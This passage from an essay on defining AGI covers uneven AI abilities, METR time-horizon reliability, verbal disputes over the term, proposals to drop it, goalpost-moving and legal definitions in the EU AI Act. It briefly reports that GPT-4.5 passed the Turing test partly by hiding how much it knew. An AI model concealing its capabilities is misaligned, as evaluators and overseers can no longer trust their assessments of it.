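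An AI system's abilities can also be uneven within one job. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks its researchers gave them that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

### How much work a system can do reliably

A system can also have an ability but not use it reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by relating a model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

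*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR results that put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. Requiring an 80% success rate therefore cut the horizon by more than 80%. If the curve through those two points kept the same shape, the horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% reliability and about half a minute at 99%.

Those last two figures are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that length is a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. In results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, the estimated difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model may therefore be little more reliable on a 5-minute task than on a 25-minute one. The estimates also depend on statistical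 choices. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

A model's 50% success rate can be an average over tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails. METR found that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability was therefore jaggedness on a smaller scale. An employer would have to check all its work on such tasks unless they knew which ones it always completed.

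A definition of AGI based on what a system "can do" should therefore specify how often it must succeed. A 50% success rate would be exceptional for a mathematician working on open problems but unacceptable for a surgeon doing routine operations. In mathematics, one success is enough if someone can check it, which helps explain how systems that make ordinary mistakes can also produce famous proofs.

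### Whether the gaps are closing

Many of the gaps are closing in absolute terms. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 scored zero in one. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

But the strongest abilities have been improving too, so the profile can stay just as jagged. Between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by 49%, from 92 minutes to 137, while the 80% horizon grew by 25%, from 20 minutes to 25. That comparison covers only two models, but over a longer period METR finds very similar trends at both levels, so the ratio between the two horizons is not shrinking much.

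Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He took estimates of how long a task AI can handle, based on METR's measurements, and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's systems could handle and 41 times as long as those Google's could. The comparison is rough, because the longer estimates are extrapolations and in May METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But it is plausible that the estimates are too long for real work, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

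It is harder to tell whether the most important gap, in storing new memories, has narrowed. Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores stop at GPT-5, and newer systems mostly retain new information by keeping notes. If notes count as memory, the newest systems probably no longer score zero on memory storage, and they would score much higher than GPT-5 overall under any of the strict rules. If notes don't count, a system could still get zero under the minimum rule even if it could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

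## Whether the dispute is only about words

Two people could agree on exactly what an AI system remembers with its notes and forgets without them, and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Sometimes such a dispute is only about the word "AGI", but people who seem to be arguing about the word often disagree about facts as well, or about what the word should be used for.

### Banning the word

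The philosopher William James described people arguing about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel clinging to its trunk. As the man walks, the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

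In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. People arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have no disagreement left, because they accept the same facts about Pluto, but people arguing about whether a man is a murderer may still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with numbered terms, one for each side's definition.

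Much of the disagreement over whether GPT-5 is an AGI is about what the term means. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use it roughly for a system that handles a wide range of tasks reasonably well, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it for one that gets full marks on their ten domains. GPT-5, which scored 57% on those domains, meets the first definition but not the second, and both groups could accept this. Much of an earlier argument about GPT-4 was also about the meaning of the term. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in it because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

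Other disagreements remain after the ban. Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, which is a question of fact whatever anyone calls the result. People can also agree about a system's test scores but disagree about its abilities. If one person expects a model with excellent exam results to run an office well and another expects it to do so badly, they could check who is right.

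Two people who agree about everything a system can and can't do, including in situations nobody has tried, could still disagree about other facts, such as how it produces its answers, how much practice it needed or whether it experiences anything. Ned Block's look-up table matters to Maudlin because of how it produces its answers, while Chollet cares about how much practice a system needed. If the two people agree about all these facts too and still argue about whether the system is intelligent, they are arguing about the word "intelligent".

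Chalmers admits that his test can fail for very basic concepts. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Intelligent" seems unlikely to be that basic, because people can say a great deal about intelligence by talking about learning, reasoning and solving problems. Conscious experience is a better candidate for such a basic concept.

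### Arguing about what a word should mean

Two sports editors could agree about every race a horse had won and still argue about whether to put it on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They disagree about which achievements the list should honour, though they may agree about how most people use "athlete". *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes disputes like this as disagreements about which of several competing concepts a word should express.

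*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that such disputes are less common than Plunkett and Sundell assume, partly because their account implies that speakers often don't know what they are saying. This objection is weaker for AGI, since researchers openly argue about how to define it.

Chalmers points out that a verbal question can have serious consequences when a law or contract uses the disputed word, or when the word carries approval or blame, as "torture" does. Until April 2026, Microsoft's commercial rights depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, so the two companies could not have settled the matter by agreeing to use different words.

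*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions of intelligence may answer different questions that use the same word. For example, "human-like" intelligence means thinking the way people do, while "human-level" intelligence means thinking as well as they do. But the paper also describes the dispute as a conflict of values between people who want a powerful tool and people who want to understand and recreate the mind. Both descriptions can be right, because an engineer and a cognitive scientist can answer their questions separately and may still compete over whose project deserves the name and the money that comes with it.

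### Whether vagueness does any harm

In June 2026 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to a drive to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away but harder to define up close. Someone setting out from Chicago doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area, because the first thousand miles are the same either way. On this view the vagueness of "AGI" is harmless, and people would naturally start arguing about the boundary as they get close to it.

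Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses a very similar picture to argue that people should stop using the term "AGI". She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when all AI was narrow, but today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. If AI had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimp level to human level, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, it could meet them years apart. One person may now use "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with web search, another for AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

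Whether the blurry boundary matters depends on what people use the word for. A driver in San Jose can give her friends a street address, so it makes no difference to them whether she has reached the Bay Area. If her employer had promised her a bonus for getting there, the boundary would matter a lot. Irving's comparison is a good defence of AGI as a direction for research, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether a contract has been met or a forecast has come true.

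Toner would replace the term with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She thinks "superintelligence" still works for AI far beyond today's, because it is still too distant for the word's vagueness to matter. But the vagueness may matter soon. Legg hasn't found a definition of superintelligence that satisfies him, and AI is already better than nearly everyone at parts of mathematics.

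### Proposals to drop or demote the term

In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues object more to making AGI the field's main goal than to the word itself. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they share a name for it. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers promise a system that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for. This makes it hard to test whether the system works under normal conditions, because nobody has specified those conditions.

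They also say that definitions contain hidden value judgments. By this argument, even a mathematical definition like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence depends partly on a judgment about which abilities are worth having. They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the alternative of improving the definition, though they admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They argue that people usually want AGI as a goal in order to unite the field around one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the term's associations will continue to encourage hype, however carefully researchers define it.

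Their case that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus is strong, since definitions vary so widely. Their wider case against the term is less certain, because companies would chase high benchmark scores under any name, and retiring "AGI" wouldn't give universities more computing power. If the field must have a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is even vaguer than AGI.

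In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nothing important would follow from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which nobody could doubt had worked and which changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Its effects would be gradual, they argue, because businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers and will also need time to reorganise around AI.

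They divide definitions into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- Definitions based on effects, such as OpenAI's, describe the world as much as the AI. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which we shouldn't.
- Definitions based on internal workings are hard to apply, because developers keep building systems that pass the tests without working inside as the testers had hoped.
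- Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that beat the tests without necessarily being useful.

The first criticism is weaker against Nilsson's employment test, which measures what a machine could do if we let it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that until people use AI widely, nobody can simulate real jobs well enough to measure that. This is a good reason to distrust a laboratory result, but trials in a few real workplaces could provide evidence much sooner than adoption across the economy.

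In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives the best reason to keep a milestone near the human level. AI that can do only some of what people do is a tool that makes workers more productive. AI that can do almost everything could act as an extra supply of workers, including AI researchers, and growth might then speed up enormously. Todd therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether the economy would change within a few years or over several decades if AI could do nearly all human work. This is a disagreement about fact, and they could state it without the word "AGI".

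Todd also objects that saying AGI is already here is "rhetorically deflationary", because people will see that life is much the same and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. This is an argument about how people should use the word, and it could be a good one even if today's systems met several reasonable definitions. It is separate from the evidence about what AI can do, since a label that is useful as a warning may not be the most accurate description.

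### When moving the goalposts is fair

People who think AI is already intelligent often accuse sceptics of changing the standard whenever AI meets it. Deni Ellis Béchard gives several examples in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Chess was treated as a mark of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after which it came up much less in discussions of intelligence. In 2015 a computer model beat the estimated human score at classifying objects in pictures. GPT-4 later scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 with little news coverage.

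The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss each skill as mechanical once a machine has it, to keep humans special. *Language Models* (2023) gives the less cynical explanation that our idea of intelligent behaviour shifts as we get used to the techniques behind it. Either explanation could be true of a particular critic, but neither shows whether the new standard for intelligence is better than the old one.

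Replacing a test is reasonable if there is evidence that it measured the wrong thing. Chess is a clear case, because Deep Blue played brilliantly but could do nothing else. The Turing test is a less clear case, because GPT-4.5 passed it partly by hiding how much it knew. Even so, anyone who said that passing it would settle the question should admit they were wrong.

Raising the standard only because a machine has met it is evasion, and so is refusing to say what result would be enough. Another warning sign is when critics demand more of machines than of people, a double standard that Chen and colleagues complain about.

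The history doesn't give much support to Béchard's suggestion that the idea of AGI itself came from raising the bar in this way. Critics who asked what else Deep Blue could do were using an old standard. In the 1950s, Simon was predicting machines with the full range of the human mind, and Gubrud's definition, published the year Deep Blue won, already required broad abilities.

Chollet's foundation has replaced its own test twice and plans to do so again. But he had already proposed in 2024, in a passage quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, that we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI. Under that rule, we should expect a new test after each success. Replacing the test is fair only if the new one really is easy for people, which is debatable for ARC-AGI-3, given OpenAI's low estimate of the average human tester's score.

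People can also lower the standard for AGI, as Huang did when he declared that AGI had arrived without mentioning his own earlier test of creating a billion-dollar company.

### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI, assuming they are meant to let independent people decide publicly whether a system is an AGI. The framework groups definitions into families by what they count as an achievement, then rates one example from each family on five questions. A rating of "high" means the definition deals with the question well.

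| | Task performance | Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | *Levels of AGI* | Human tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Learning efficiency (Chollet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could independent evaluators agree on the result? | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Does it require real breadth? | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| Does it say whether the system must act autonomously? | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
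| Does it specify the standard, such as which people to compare with? | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Will results stay comparable over time? | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A definition can get a high rating on autonomy whether it requires autonomy or says it isn't needed, as long as the answer is clear. There is deliberately no total score. A sixth, unrated part records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies, who can check or appeal the decision, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it.

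The framework also covers the view that no single definition is possible or desirable. That view rates low on the first question, and the other four don't apply because it sets no threshold.

Aguilera Briones then tests the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the task-performance family could support it, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The economic definition gives no clear answer without evidence that AI can replace workers widely. The other three families don't support the claim. It sounds convincing because it uses the same comparison with a well-educated adult as Hendrycks and colleagues, but it doesn't require a match in all ten of their domains.

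Nobody can judge the claim publicly until its supporters specify the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and who decides. This conclusion is more modest than saying the claim is false, and it holds up better than the individual results, which rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. For example, Chollet's family of definitions doesn't support the claim, partly because of low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the best models can now solve nearly all of those puzzles.

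The ratings are open to dispute too. Four of the five examples are published definitions, but Aguilera Briones assembled the task-performance example from common phrases. It rates badly largely because it leaves so much out. Legg's test for minimal AGI also measures task performance, but it compares the AI with typical people on a large set of tasks, so it would probably rate much better. Chollet's high rating for testability fits his puzzles but not his formula, which nobody can calculate exactly.

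More fundamentally, a definition can rate highly on the five questions mostly by being precise. An exam in heraldry, knitting patterns, cricket scoring and seven other unrelated subjects could earn five high ratings if it had a published pass mark, a permanent set of questions and a rule that the system may wait for instructions. Hardly anyone would accept it as a definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones says that a low rating doesn't mean a definition misdescribes intelligence, and by the same reasoning a high one doesn't mean it describes intelligence well. No one else has tried the framework yet, so it is also unclear whether two people using it would give the same ratings.

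Goldfeder and colleagues' criteria of feasibility, consistency and assessability only partly overlap with these, so the choice of criteria also needs a defence. Aguilera Briones accepts this and says that people who want a definition for forecasting, or for triggering safety measures early, should weigh the questions differently.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The European Union's AI Act shows how different a definition can be when lawmakers write it for a specific purpose. In the wording quoted by the European Commission, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It must also be suitable for building into many other products. The definition doesn't mention people, so a model can qualify while being worse than a typical adult at most things.

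That suits the law's purpose. Hundreds of companies may build products on the same model, and they need to know its limits whether or not it matches a human. If the rules applied only to models that match humans, they would exclude most of the models businesses already depend on.

"Significant generality" is still vague. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the European Commission considered it "not feasible" to say precisely what qualifies, because models vary so much in their abilities and uses. The Commission instead uses a rough measure, described in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

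The Commission treats this figure as a convenience. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier draft suggested 10²², a tenth as much. The rule has exceptions in both directions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model that can only transcribe speech, which isn't general-purpose however much computing went into it. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is broad enough. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

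Even the law's higher category, for models that pose "systemic risk", compares a model with other models rather than with humans. It covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the law presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

A US defence law from December 2025 takes the opposite approach. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) directs the Defense Department to set up a committee to plan for AI that might "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but its list of definitions omits the term. This does little harm, because the committee only has to analyse trends, develop policies and write a report, and nobody faces a fine for misjudging what AGI means. Irving's comparison fits this law well, but it would be a weak justification for the same gap in the EU's Act, which places duties on companies.

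A forecaster needs an event that people can recognise when it happens and that comes early enough to be worth predicting, but these aims can conflict. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* warns that by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the developments that matter most will already have happened. One alternative it lists is the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer make much difference. That day would matter enormously, but it would be very hard to identify because their influence might fade gradually. The milestones that Todd takes from the forecasting group AI Futures are a compromise. The first is AI that could replace all the software engineers on a leading AI project, which outsiders could at least partly check.

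A psychologist studying the general factor needs scores from many systems on many tests, to see which abilities correlate, but she doesn't need a threshold. Krakauer finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work. The work wouldn't have settled their argument, though, because they wanted to know about particular machines and a general factor describes a population.
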